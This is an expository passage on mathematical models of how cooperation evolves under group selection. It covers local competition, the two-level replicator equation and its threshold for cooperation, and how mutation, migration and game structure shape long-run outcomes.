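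Extinction makes a population more cooperative if groups with few cooperators are more likely to die out. But extinction can only remove groups, so another process has to keep creating differences between them. In *Group-level events are catalysts in the evolution of cooperation*, Simon and Pilosov (2016) combine selective extinction with assorted splitting in a model loosely based on hunter-gatherers. They argue that such events allow uncooperative populations to become cooperative in ways that individual births and deaths alone would not.

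The size of the new groups matters too. A group founded by one individual starts out uniform, so the founders' differences all lie between groups. In *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities*, Henriques, van Vliet and Doebeli (2021) simulated groups of cells that break up in many different ways, to find which way could withstand the highest rate of mutation to cheating. For groups of a single species, releasing single cells worked best. But a single cell cannot found a community of several species that depend on each other, and for such communities larger offspring groups did better if there was no migration. Cheaters travel with those larger groups, and it helped if bigger groups also split more often.

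Splits and extinctions keep changing the groups, so a condition for cooperation to spread may hold now but not later. Simon, Fletcher and Doebeli (2012), in *Hamilton's Rule in Multi-level Selection Models*, examined the best-known such condition, that cooperation spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. In their two-level model, the traditional version generally failed to predict even the direction of selection. They found corrected versions that predicted the direction but not the long-term outcome. The early direction was also a poor guide to the outcome in the isolated groups A and B, where cooperators gained for two generations before they declined.

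### The cancellation effect

In all the models so far, a successful group can replace any other group, but real groups compete mostly with their neighbours. Shilluk settlements, for example, lie in a line along the west bank of the Nile, and feuds usually break out between adjacent ones. *The cancellation effect at the group level* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2020) shows that such local competition can make cooperation much harder to evolve.

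Biologists already knew of this effect among individuals. If offspring stay close to their parents, cooperators tend to have cooperators as neighbours, which should help them. But they may also compete with those neighbours for space. A cooperator's help then produces offspring that displace other cooperators, and the advantage cancels out. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* explains that cooperation therefore has to be more local than competition, so that individuals are more closely related to those they help than to those they compete with.

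*Super-additive cooperation* describes a simple case in which a cooperative group defeats an uncooperative one and replaces it with a daughter group that is also cooperative. If parent and daughter each face unrelated groups next, both are likely to win, but if they face each other, neither has an advantage and the benefits of cooperation are wasted.

In Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, groups are arranged in a ring. An individual can replace a member of its own group, a group can copy itself, or two individuals in adjacent groups can swap places. Defectors reproduce more than cooperators within a group, but groups with more cooperators copy themselves more often. Under local competition, the copy nearly always replaces one of the two neighbouring groups. Under global competition, any group may die, and the groups between it and the copied group shift one place to make room.

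Let g be the group's benefit from full cooperation, which is b − c in the donation game. If individuals are as likely to die from replacement within their group as from replacement of the whole group, cooperation spreads under global competition when

g/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀,

and, with many groups, under local competition when

g/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁).

Here r₀ measures how much more alike members of the same group are than random members of the population, and r₁ measures this for members of adjacent groups. The condition for global competition is the Price equation's condition in another form. Under local competition, resemblance within a group counts only to the extent that it exceeds resemblance between adjacent groups. If r₀ is 0.5 and r₁ is 0.4, the required g/c is 1 under global competition and 5 under local competition. The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 has a g/c of 2, so it meets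 only the global condition.

This example holds r₀ fixed, but local competition tends to raise it, which helps cooperators a little. Even so, Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that under weak selection the local threshold is still higher whenever there are more than three groups. (With two or three, every group is next to every other.) Their simulations with stronger selection show a similar gap.

The gap closes if there is no migration. Every group is then uniform almost all the time, and the cooperative groups descended from one ancestor form an unbroken stretch of the ring. Replacements inside the stretch change nothing under either scheme, so only contests between unlike groups matter, and the cooperative group has its full advantage in those. The cancellation effect therefore does not alter Traulsen and Nowak's basic rule, but only because they assume that groups become uniform before they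 compete. The gap also closes when migration is so heavy that neighbouring groups are no more alike than distant ones.

Researchers commonly use F_ST, a genetic measure of how much groups differ that corresponds to r₀, to estimate how favourable a population is to cooperation. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that using F_ST alone assumes global competition, so the estimates are too high wherever groups mainly fight or displace their neighbours. Correcting them would require data on how similar neighbouring groups are and how a group's success depends on its neighbours.

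### When groups also face a prisoner's dilemma

Local competition can also help cooperation if groups benefit their neighbours as well as competing with them. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (June 2026) studied a case where cooperation is at a disadvantage both within and between groups. An individual can cooperate to any degree from 0 to 1, and those who cooperate less than others in their group have more offspring. Each group also plays the same kind of game with its two neighbours, using its members' average level of cooperation, so a cooperative group lowers its own payoff and raises its neighbours' payoffs. Cooperative groups don't grow faster either, because the model holds the average birth rate constant. If groups met at random, cooperation would die out even without selection within groups.

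The simulations arrange 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals in a ring. Cooperation has a benefit of 2.5 and a cost of 1. When a group splits, one daughter group stays in place and the other replaces a neighbouring group. Whether cooperation survives depends on which groups split and which neighbours they replace.

A simplified case with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why. Suppose a long stretch of fully cooperative groups borders a long stretch of fully uncooperative ones.

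| Group | Payoff |
| --- | --- |
| Cooperative, inside its stretch | 2 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.5 |
| Uncooperative, at the border | 1.5 |
| Uncooperative, inside its stretch | 0 |

Under one rule, groups with high payoffs split more often and replace a random neighbour. The most successful groups are deep inside the cooperative stretch, so they replace only groups like themselves. At the border, the uncooperative group splits more often than the cooperative one, so the cooperative stretch shrinks. This is the cancellation effect again. In the simulations, cooperation disappeared under this rule even without selection inside groups.

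Now suppose a random group splits and replaces whichever neighbour has the lower payoff. The cooperative group at the border has neighbours with payoffs of 2 and 1.5, so it replaces the one with 1.5, which is uncooperative. The uncooperative group at the border has neighbours with payoffs of 0.5 and 0, so it replaces the one with 0, which is also uncooperative. The border can therefore move only in the cooperators' favour. The same happens if a random group dies and a daughter of its more successful neighbour takes its place. In this simplified case, both rules favour cooperation whenever b is more than twice c.

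In the full simulations, too, cooperation persisted at intermediate levels under both rules, for a range of strengths of within-group selection. It was somewhat lower when a death came before the split. Its persistence depended on selection between neighbouring groups, and did not require favouring the most successful groups in the whole population when deciding which would split. Favouring them raised cooperation only when within-group selection was fairly strong and splits created little variation, and only if the preference was moderate.

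Cooperation was higher when splits were more uneven than coin tosses would make them. In the model, this means that members with the same level of cooperation tend to go the same way, a form of assorted splitting. Some simulations set the spread at five times what coin tosses would produce (before a cap that ruled out impossible numbers), which is a strong assumption for groups of a hundred.

The groups also turn over quickly. At the weakest nonzero within-group selection that Ispolatov and colleagues used, a group whose members' cooperation levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1 would lose only about 0.008 of its average cooperation in the average time a group takes to split once. Traulsen and Nowak assume the opposite, that evolution within a group finishes before the group splits. This can work in their model because groups are small enough, and selection weak enough, for cooperators sometimes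 to take over a group by luck. In groups of a hundred with steady selection against cooperation, cooperation depends on frequent splits instead.

Cooperation sometimes survived stronger within-group selection. Ispolatov and colleagues simulated a square grid of 2,500 groups, each with four neighbours, using a benefit of 4.5 and groups that split very unevenly. When within-group selection was 20 times as strong as in the weakest setting, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59. Doubling that strength lowered the average to 0.51.

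## The strength of group competition needed to sustain cooperation

The simulations by Ispolatov and colleagues show how much cooperation survives at particular strengths of within-group selection. Finding the exact strength at which cooperation disappears requires a model simple enough to solve. Shishi Luo introduced one in *A unifying framework reveals key properties of multilevel selection* (2013). *Scaling limits of a model for selection at two scales* (Luo and Mattingly, 2017) worked out its long-run behaviour, and *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) extended it to games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

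The model applies to any trait that helps an individual within its group but harms the group. Luo and Mattingly give the example of a virus, with each infected host as a group. A fast-replicating strain outcompetes slower ones inside the host, but if it makes the host too sick to move about, the host passes on less virus. This conflict may explain why myxomatosis became less deadly to rabbits in Australia.

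### Births and deaths at two levels

As in the earlier model with separate selection strengths, the population consists of m groups with n members each, and two kinds of event change it:

1. An individual reproduces, at a rate of 1 + w_I × its payoff. The offspring replaces a random member of the same group.
2. A group with a fraction x of cooperators makes an exact copy of itself, at a rate of Λ(1 + w_G G(x)). The copy replaces a random group.

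As before, the weights w_I and w_G measure how strongly payoffs affect individual and group births. Λ is the basic rate of group births when the basic rate of individual births is set to 1. Group births need not be rare, so mixed groups can compete before within-group selection has made them uniform.

Within a group, cooperators replace defectors at rate n x(1 − x)(1 + w_I × cooperator payoff), and defectors replace cooperators at a rate given by the same formula with the defector's payoff. Each replacement changes x by 1/n. On average, x therefore falls at a rate of w_I x(1 − x)π(x), where π(x) is the defector's payoff minus the cooperator's. This is the replicator equation for a single group. Random variation around this average is proportional to 1/n, so it vanishes in infinitely large groups.

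Among the groups, those with composition x increase their share at a rate of Λw_G(G(x) − Ḡ), where Ḡ is the average collective payoff over all groups. Dividing both rates by w_I, which only changes the unit of time, gives the two-level replicator equation for infinitely many, infinitely large groups:

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x)π(x) f] + λ f (G(x) − Ḡ), with λ = Λw_G/w_I.

Here f is the density of groups at composition x, so the fraction of groups with between 70 and 80 per cent cooperators is the area under f between 0.7 and 0.8. The first term moves every mixed group towards defection at the rate it would change in isolation. The second term increases the share of groups whose collective payoff is above average and reduces the share of those below it, without changing the composition of any group. The parameter λ is the relative strength of between-group selection.

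In the donation game π(x) is c and G(x) is (b − c)x. With b = 3 and c = 1 the equation becomes

∂f/∂t = ∂/∂x [x(1 − x) f] + 2λ f (x − x̄),

where x̄ is the average fraction of cooperators. This is the case that Luo and Mattingly solved, since they gave one type a constant advantage inside groups and made a group's birth rate rise in a straight line with the share of the other type. (Their λ also includes the payoffs, so it is twice the λ used here.)

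### Why the most cooperative groups decide the outcome

The outcome depends on how many groups start out very close to full cooperation, rather than on how common cooperators are overall at the start. The tail exponent θ measures how rare these groups are. The fraction of groups in which less than a small fraction ε of members defect is roughly proportional to ε^θ, so a larger θ means fewer such groups. Mathematicians call θ the Hölder exponent near x = 1, where x is the fraction of cooperators in a group.

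The simplest starting distributions with a given θ have the density θ(1 − x)^(θ − 1), where x is the fraction of cooperators in a group. The fraction of groups that start with x above 1 − ε is then exactly ε^θ. If θ is 1, groups are spread evenly over all compositions. If θ is 2, the density falls in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1, so one group in 100 starts with more than 90 per cent cooperators and one in 10,000 with more than 99 per cent.

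These few groups matter because they stay cooperative the longest. To count the groups that have less than 1 per cent defectors after a time t, one can ignore group deaths for now, because they occur at random across all groups and so do not affect proportions.

In a group made up almost entirely of cooperators, the share of defectors grows by a factor of e^(π(1)t), where π(1) is the defector's advantage in an all-cooperator group. A group that has just under 1 per cent defectors at time t must therefore have started with a share smaller by that factor. The fraction of groups that did so is proportional to e^(−θπ(1)t). Meanwhile, each of them has multiplied by about e^(λG(1)t), because its collective payoff was close to G(1) throughout. The number of nearly all-cooperator groups thus grows at the rate

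λG(1) − θπ(1).

All-defector groups grow at the rate λG(0). Cooperation survives if the first rate is higher, that is, if λ exceeds the threshold

λ* = θπ(1) / (G(1) − G(0)).

The numerator contains an individual's gain from defecting among cooperators, and the denominator is a group's gain from full cooperation compared with full defection. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 2, the threshold is λ* = 2 × 1/2 = 1.

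In a general prisoner's dilemma, λ* is θ(T − R)/(R − P). It does not depend on the sucker's payoff S, because the outcome depends on groups that are nearly all cooperators, where cooperators rarely meet a defector. Lowering S from −1 to −10 would leave λ* at 1. In a finite population that starts with a single cooperator, the same change would make cooperation harder to establish, because the cooperator's descendants first have to spread among defectors.

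### The long-run mix of groups

The same growth rates give the average payoff. Without group deaths, the total number of groups grows at λ times their average collective payoff. If cooperation survives, this must in the long run equal the growth rate of the nearly all-cooperator groups, from which the other cooperative groups descend. Therefore λḠ = λG(1) − θπ(1), which one can rewrite as

Ḡ = (λ*/λ)G(0) + (1 − λ*/λ)G(1).

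At the threshold the average payoff equals that of an all-defector group, and as λ rises it approaches that of an all-cooperator group. (The 2022 preprint by Cooney and colleagues prints the first ratio upside down, as λ/λ*. This makes no difference in the donation game, where G(0) is 0, but in other games it would let the average payoff grow without limit.)

At λ = 4, the running example has a long-run average payoff of (1 − 1/4) × 2 = 1.5. Since the collective payoff is 2x, on average 75 per cent of individuals cooperate. The groups are not all alike, however. Their compositions follow the distribution that statisticians call Beta(6, 2), with density

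f(x) = 42x⁵(1 − x).

The most common group composition is 83 per cent cooperators. About 15 per cent of groups have more than 90 per cent cooperators, and 6 per cent have fewer than half. Every mixed group loses cooperators, but groups with more than 75 per cent cooperators multiply fast enough to replace those whose share of cooperators falls.

A population with the initial density 2(1 − x) starts with 33 per cent cooperators. At λ = 4, this share rises to 61 per cent after one unit of time and 71 per cent after two. At λ = 0.5, below the threshold, it falls to 23 per cent after one unit and 8 per cent after three.

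The table shows how much depends on θ when b = 3 and c = 1.

| θ | Groups that start above 90% cooperators | Threshold λ* | Long-run cooperation at λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.25 | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 88% |
| 2 | 1% | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 4 | 0% |

For the donation game, λ* is θc/(b − c). Cooney and colleagues rearrange the condition λ > λ* into a rule about benefits and costs:

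b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

With θ = 2, cooperation survives if the benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost when λ = 4, or more than three times the cost when λ = 1. The size of the benefit makes no difference in a single well-mixed group, but here a larger benefit widens the gap between cooperative and uncooperative groups. The rule resembles Traulsen and Nowak's b/c > 1 + n/m, with θ/λ in place of the ratio of group size to number of groups.

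### What Cooney and Mori proved

The growth-rate argument is only a sketch, and for some years the full result was known only for games whose within-group equation has an explicit solution. Cooney and Mori (2022), in *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection*, proved it for every prisoner's dilemma. Their proof also covers models not based on a game, provided that payoffs change smoothly with x, defectors have an advantage in every group, and all-cooperator groups do better than all-defector groups. If λ exceeds λ* and the starting distribution has a definite θ, the population converges to the steady state with that same θ, because neither kind of selection changes θ. For each λ above the threshold there are infinitely many possible steady states, one for each value of θ that is small enough.

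Some starting distributions have no definite θ. As one looks closer and closer to full cooperation, groups may be alternately plentiful and scarce, so the tail sometimes looks like θ = 1 and sometimes like θ = 3. Cooney and Mori show that such a population never settles down. In the donation game with λ = 4, its average payoff up to time t keeps moving between 1.25 and 1.75, the long-run values for θ = 3 and θ = 1. The lower exponent sets the threshold strength of group competition, below which defectors take over. Above the threshold, cooperation persists in the sense that the share of cooperators keeps returning above some fixed level, though it could become very low in between.

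Groups can also play different games. The type of group with the highest growth rate, λG(1) − θπ(1), takes over the population, provided cooperation can survive in it. Suppose some groups play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, and others play it with b = 4 and c = 2. Full cooperation gives a payoff of 2 in both games, but with θ = 2 and λ = 4 the growth rates are 6 and 4, so the groups with the smaller temptation to defect take over.

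### How far the result depends on the starting groups

The dependence on θ is hard to accept biologically, because it makes the long-run outcome depend on groups too rare to observe. Luo and Mattingly show this with two extreme cases. If even a tiny fraction of groups starts with only cooperators, those groups never change and eventually take over at any λ above 0. If every group starts with at least some fixed fraction of defectors, however small, defectors eventually take over at any λ.

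In the second case, cooperation can be common for a long time before it declines. Suppose 1 per cent of groups start with 99.9 per cent cooperators and the rest contain only defectors, with b = 3, c = 1 and λ = 4. After one unit of time, the cooperative groups have multiplied and 96 per cent of the population cooperates. But defectors are spreading inside those groups, and there are no groups with a higher share of cooperators to replace them. Cooperation falls to 50 per cent after 6.9 units and 4 per cent after 10.

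Any finite number of infinitely large mixed groups has a gap between its most cooperative group and full cooperation. If 10,000 groups have the Beta(6, 2) distribution, the most cooperative one typically starts with about 0.2 per cent defectors and reaches half after 6.1 units of time. By then every other group will also be at least half defectors, since the share of cooperators in each group only falls and a copy is never more cooperative than its parent. With 100 million groups, this would still take only 10.7 units. A unit is 1/w_I individual lifetimes, so it can be long if selection is weak. Still, the steady state lasts forever only because an infinite population has groups arbitrarily close to full cooperation.

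### Chance inside groups

This conclusion changes for real groups because they are finite and can lose their last defector by chance. Without mutation, one type eventually reaches fixation, but Luo and Mattingly expect a large population to stay close to the Beta distribution for a long time first. They sketch an argument for this but do not prove it.

Chance can make cooperation much easier to sustain. If there are infinitely many finite groups, some mixed groups lose all their defectors almost immediately. Without mutation or migration, these groups remain all-cooperator, and in the donation game they then outgrow every other kind. Any strength of group competition λ above 0 is then enough, and θ no longer matters. This result requires so many groups that even very unlikely events happen in some of them. When groups have thousands of members and selection against cooperation is strong,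 they may lose their last defector too rarely for this process to sustain cooperation.

Chance disappears from the mathematics only in some limits. Luo and Mattingly also study a limit in which selection within groups weakens as groups get larger, and selection between groups weakens as their number grows. Chance then remains important at both levels, and the mix of groups never follows a fixed path. *Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* (2019) takes an intermediate limit, which keeps chance inside groups but removes it from competition between them. In this limit, the population can approach its long-run state exponentially fast, at a rate that does not depend on the starting distribution, although convergence is slower in some borderline cases. The extreme sensitivity to the tail of the starting distribution therefore comes from leaving out chance inside groups.

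### Mutation and migration

Mutation has the opposite effect. Suppose cooperators turn into defectors at a rate of 0.001 per unit of time in the running example, and groups are infinitely large. An all-cooperator group is then half defectors after 6.9 units and has only 10 per cent cooperators after 9.1. Faster group reproduction does not help, because each copy has the same composition as its parent and declines with it. No group can have a larger share of cooperators than one that started with only cooperators, so cooperation disappears at every value of λ. If defectors also mutate into cooperators, the population keeps only the few cooperators that mutation supplies. Making mutation rarer delays the decline only a little. At a rate of one in a million, an all-cooperator group is half defectors after 13.8 units.

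Migration also makes the most cooperative group less cooperative if newcomers are a random sample of the population, because they include a larger share of defectors than the group does. This happens however strongly groups compete.

The threshold λ* thus depends on leaving out both chance within groups and mutation, which have opposite effects. With chance inside infinitely many groups and no mutation, cooperation needs almost no between-group selection, whereas with mutation and no chance, no amount is enough. In a real population, the outcome depends on how often groups lose their defectors by chance compared with how often mutants or migrants bring them back, so group size and migration matter as well as λ. Older models include some of these processes. Cooney describes one by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that keeps the chance term, and Ogura and Shimakura later proved that it converges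 to a steady state.

Uneven splits, as well as luck, can renew cooperative groups. They raised cooperation in the simulations by Ispolatov and colleagues, but the two-level equation leaves them out because it assumes exact copying.

Migration does not have to be random either. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) analyses finite groups whose members move in response to local conditions. It concludes that cooperation can thrive if movement helps cooperators find each other, but that dividing a population into groups is not enough by itself.

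Mutation also does much less damage if selection within a group favours cooperation once most members cooperate, as in the stag hunt, because selection then removes the few defectors that mutation introduces. Alexiou and Cooney (2025) show in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* that, without mutation, any amount of competition between groups leads to full cooperation in such games.

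### Different kinds of group competition

Alexiou and Cooney mainly study groups whose birth rate depends on the other groups in the population as well as on their own composition. In their model, two groups compete, and the winner replaces the loser with a copy of itself. In one version, taken from simulations by the anthropologist Robert Boyd and colleagues, a group's chance of winning is one half plus half the difference between its fraction of cooperators and its opponent's. An all-cooperator group therefore always beats an all-defector group, and a group with 80 per cent cooperators has a 60 per cent chance of beating a group with 60 per cent cooperators.

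This version reduces to the two-level replicator equation with x in place of G(x). The threshold in the donation game is therefore θc, which is 2 in the running example, whether the benefit is 3 or 300. A larger benefit helps sustain cooperation only if it makes cooperative groups more likely to win.

For contest rules that do not reduce to the earlier equation, Alexiou and Cooney prove that selection still preserves the tail of the starting distribution and that defectors still take over if group competition is weak enough. They conjecture, but do not prove, a formula for the exact threshold, and it agrees well with their numerical simulations. The importance of groups made up almost entirely of cooperators therefore does not seem to depend on exactly how groups compete.

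Local competition between groups is a bigger problem. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect their cancellation effect in every model where groups compete mainly with their neighbours, and they name Luo's model as one that researchers could extend to include such competition. In the extended model, a given λ would support less cooperation.

### How large λ could be

A threshold of λ = 1 is more demanding than it sounds. λ is the product of Λ and w_G/w_I. Since individuals reproduce at a basic rate of 1, Λ is roughly the number of times a group is replaced during the lifetime of one of its members. If groups and individuals are equally sensitive to payoffs, λ = 1 means that groups turn over as fast as individuals do.

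Most animal groups probably last longer than that. If groups last ten times as long as their members, Λ is 0.1. To reach λ = 1, group births would have to be ten times as sensitive to payoffs as individual births. If both were equally sensitive and θ = 2, the benefit of cooperation would have to exceed 1 + 2/0.1 = 21 times its cost.

This fits *Simulation of group selection models*, an author's summary of a simulation study in the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biology*, which concludes that in humans and most other animals, selection between groups is realistically too weak to spread a gene that selection between individuals opposes. The two-level equation does not establish this by itself, because λ* can be small if b/c is large or if many groups start out highly cooperative. But it does show that if groups turn over slowly, another factor must offset this for cooperation to persist.

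Cultural groups could have a much higher Λ, since a village can copy its neighbour's customs without anyone dying. But individuals can also copy a successful defector faster than they can raise children, so the effect of imitation on λ depends on how much it speeds up both competition between groups and competition within them.

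## Why strong group competition can still miss the best outcome

The threshold λ* is the minimum level of group competition that cooperation needs to survive, but it does not determine how well the population can do above that level. In the donation game, as λ grows, the average payoff approaches that of an all-cooperator group, which is the most any group can earn. In some other games, a mixed group earns more than an all-cooperator group, and the population falls short of the best payoff even with unlimited competition between groups.

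### Games in which a mixed group does best

A group does best with some defectors, as mentioned earlier, if a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators, or

2R < S + T.

A prisoner's dilemma can meet this condition when help has diminishing returns. In a donation game with b = 2.5 and c = 1, for example, the efforts of two cooperators might partly duplicate each other, so that each gets 0.5 instead of 1.5. The payoffs are then T = 2.5, R = 0.5, P = 0 and S = −1, so 2R = 1 is less than S + T = 1.5. The collective payoff is G(x) = 1.5x − x².

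| Fraction of cooperators, x | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Collective payoff, G(x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.625 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 1.875 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The best group has 75 per cent cooperators and earns 0.5625. In every mixed group, defectors still earn 1 + x more than cooperators, so within-group selection pushes the group towards full defection.

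### What happens as group competition gets stronger

In this game a defector among cooperators gains π(1) = 2, and an all-cooperator group earns only 0.5 more than an all-defector one. The threshold is therefore λ* = 2θ/0.5 = 4θ. If the tail exponent θ is 2, the threshold is 8, and above it the long-run average payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 8/λ).

| λ (with θ = 2) | Average payoff | Cooperators in the most common kind of group |
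| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 0.25 | 14% |
| 40 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 80 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 800 | 0.495 | 49% |
| No limit | 0.5 | 50% |

Groups with 75 per cent cooperators multiply faster than any others, but the population ends up concentrated at 50 per cent cooperators. Its payoff there is 0.5, the same as that of an all-cooperator group and below the 0.5625 that groups with 75 per cent cooperators receive.

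Cooney first found this effect in a family of games that includes this one, chosen because their within-group equation can be solved explicitly. In the later paper on general two-strategy games, Cooney extended the analysis to every prisoner's dilemma and named the effect "the shadow of lower-level selection". Cooney and Mori then proved that the population's long-run average payoff cannot exceed that of an all-cooperator group, even if the starting distribution has no definite θ.

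The graph of G(x) is a parabola, so the 50 per cent group is as far below the best mixture as full cooperation is above it. If the best mixture has 80 per cent cooperators, the population gathers at 60 per cent. In Cooney's computed example with this mixture, most groups have no more than 60 per cent cooperators even at λ = 300.

The gap can be much larger. If the collective payoff is close to 3x(1 − x), evenly mixed groups earn about 0.75, and all-cooperator groups earn hardly more than all-defector groups. The population then ends up close to full defection, however strong the competition between groups is.

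This case may have mattered for early cells. Cooney and colleagues point out that a cell needs a balanced set of genes, but each gene would gain by copying itself faster than the others. In this model, competition between cells cannot preserve both slow-copying and fast-copying genes if a cell with only slow-copying genes does no better than one with only fast-copying genes. Joining the genes in a chromosome eases the conflict because they are then copied together.

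### Why the all-cooperator payoff is the limit

A copy has the same composition as its parent and declines with it, so a group and all its descendants follow the replicator equation as a single lineage.

In the example, a lineage that starts with 99 per cent cooperators falls to 50 per cent after 2.5 units of time, while one that starts with 99.99 per cent takes 4.8 units. Both take 1.3 units to fall from 90 to 50 per cent. The extra time in the second lineage all comes at the beginning, when nearly everybody cooperates and the payoff is close to 0.5.

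Any lineage that still has many cooperators at a late date must therefore have started very close to full cooperation and stayed there for most of its history, so its growth rate over that history is close to λG(1). It passes through the better mixtures of cooperators and defectors only once, and within-group selection determines how quickly.

Cooney and colleagues turn this into a bound. Leaving group deaths aside, a lineage can multiply by time t by no more than

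e^(λG(1)t) × e^(λB), where B = ∫₀¹ [G(q) − G(1)]₊ / (q(1 − q)π(q)) dq.

The subscript plus limits the integral to compositions q at which a group earns more than an all-cooperator group. Dividing by q(1 − q)π(q), the speed at which cooperators decline, weights each composition by how long the lineage stays near it. B is the total extra payoff the lineage earns while passing through these compositions.

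In the example, B is about 0.085, the payoff that a lineage at full cooperation accumulates in 0.17 units of time. The whole passage through the better mixtures is therefore worth only 0.17 extra units of time at full cooperation. This holds for any value of λ, because stronger group competition raises the value of the passage and the value of time at full cooperation in the same proportion.

The last step is to add group deaths back in. Because the number of groups is constant, groups must die as fast as the average group multiplies. If the average payoff stayed above G(1), deaths would outpace the growth of every lineage, and the groups would eventually add up to less than the whole population. This is impossible, so the average can exceed G(1) only for a while, for example if all groups start with about 75 per cent cooperators.

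This also explains why the population gathers at 50 per cent cooperators when λ is large. The average payoff is then close to 0.5. Groups with between 50 and 100 per cent cooperators earn more than that, so a lineage of groups grows relative to the rest as its share of cooperators falls through this range. Below 50 per cent, the lineage earns less than average and shrinks, so groups are most common around 50 per cent.

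The argument assumes infinitely large groups, in which the share of cooperators falls steadily. In a finite group, that share stays the same until a birth changes it. If groups copied themselves many times between such births, groups with 75 per cent cooperators could spread before within-group selection had much effect, and the average payoff could exceed 0.5. Uneven splits might also matter. Cooney leaves open whether the limit persists in models where groups vary in size, split and merge.

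The limit seems to hold even when groups compete differently. Alexiou and Cooney find it in numerical solutions of their model of contests between pairs of groups, and their conjectured formulas agree, but they have not proved it. The limit also usually holds when individuals interact differently within groups, although *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) reports an exception for direct reciprocity, in which the same partners meet repeatedly.

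### Hawk-dove games

In a hawk-dove game, within-group selection leads to a stable mixture instead of full defection. Group competition therefore has to improve on that mixture, and the threshold becomes

λ* = θπ(1) / (G(1) − G(x_eq)),

where x_eq is the fraction of cooperators in the stable mixture. Below the threshold, every group ends up at x_eq. Above it, the population contains a range of groups between x_eq and full cooperation. Cooney derived the threshold and conjectured that populations above it converge to such a range. Cooney and Mori confirmed this with their method for populations that contain several types of group.

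The earlier hawk-dove example raises S to 1 in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Its stable mixture of half cooperators and half defectors earns 1.5, while an all-cooperator group earns 2. With θ = 2, group competition makes a difference only above a threshold of 2 × 1/0.5 = 4, compared with 1 in the donation game. The threshold is higher because a defector among cooperators still gains 1, but a group gains only 0.5 from full cooperation instead of 2.

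Once λ exceeds 4, the two games have the same average payoff, 2 − 2/λ. The cooperation that within-group selection maintains by itself raises the average payoff when group competition is weak, but not when it is strong.

Raising S further makes the stable mixture more productive, so there is less room for group competition to improve on it. The table uses T = 3, R = 2, P = 0 and θ = 2, so an all-cooperator group earns 2 whatever the value of S.

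| S | Stable mixture | Its payoff | Best possible group payoff | Threshold λ* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% cooperators | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1.8 | 2.025 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 66% | 1.97 | 2.07 | 58 |
| 2.5 | 71% | 2.14 | 2.16 | None |

At the stable mixture, cooperators and defectors earn the same average payoff, so the group's average equals a cooperator's. A cooperator gets R from other cooperators and S from defectors, so its average lies between R and S. An all-cooperator group averages R, so the mixture earns less than that group if S is below R and more if S is above R.

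The game in the last row has S above R, so it is an anti-coordination game rather than a hawk-dove game. Group competition has no long-run effect in this game, however strong it is. A lineage that stays near full cooperation grows more slowly than one at the stable mixture, so every group ends up at 71 per cent cooperators. Groups with 79 per cent would earn slightly more, but within-group selection removes the extra cooperators. The average payoff of 2.14 is higher than that of an all-cooperator group, so the usual limit applies only when full cooperation pays more than the stable mixture.

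If S also exceeds T, within-group selection produces more cooperators than is best for the group. With S = 3.5, the stable mixture has 78 per cent cooperators, but the group does best with 72 per cent. Group competition cannot correct this excess either. Cooney questions whether "cooperation" is still the right word in this case.

### Cooperation as a matter of degree

So far a cooperator's contribution has been fixed. Cooney and colleagues also study a game in which individuals exert different amounts of effort, and each receives

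a × (partner's effort) − (own effort) × (partner's effort).

An individual always earns more by making less effort, provided that the partner makes some effort. But if everyone makes the same effort e, each earns e(a − e), which is highest at e = a/2. With a = 10, the best common effort is 5, and each earns 25.

Suppose cooperators exert effort e and defectors exert none. An all-cooperator group earns e(10 − e) per member, while a lone defector in it earns 10e, so the gain from defecting is e². Doubling the effort thus quadruples the temptation to defect, while the benefit of an all-cooperator group less than doubles. Above the threshold, the long-run average payoff is

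e(10 − e) − (θ/λ)e².

| Cooperators' effort | Payoff of an all-cooperator group | Threshold λ* | Average payoff at λ = θ | Average payoff at λ = 4θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 0.11θ | 8 | 8.75 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 0.33θ | 12.5 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.67θ | 8 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | θ | 0 | 18.75 |

With a = 10 and no effort by defectors, the average payoff is highest when cooperators exert an effort of 5λ/(λ + θ), which is 2.5 at λ = θ. An effort of 5 would be best if everybody made it, but at this λ it gives an average payoff of 0, because λ is exactly at the threshold and defectors take over. The best effort rises to 4 at λ = 4θ and approaches 5 only as λ grows without limit.

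Cooney and colleagues call this effort "second best". The term comes from economics, where Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster developed a general theory of it in 1956. They showed that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, it may no longer be desirable to meet the others. In this game, the unmet condition is universal cooperation. Since some individuals will defect, it is better for cooperators to exert less effort than would be ideal in a group without defectors.

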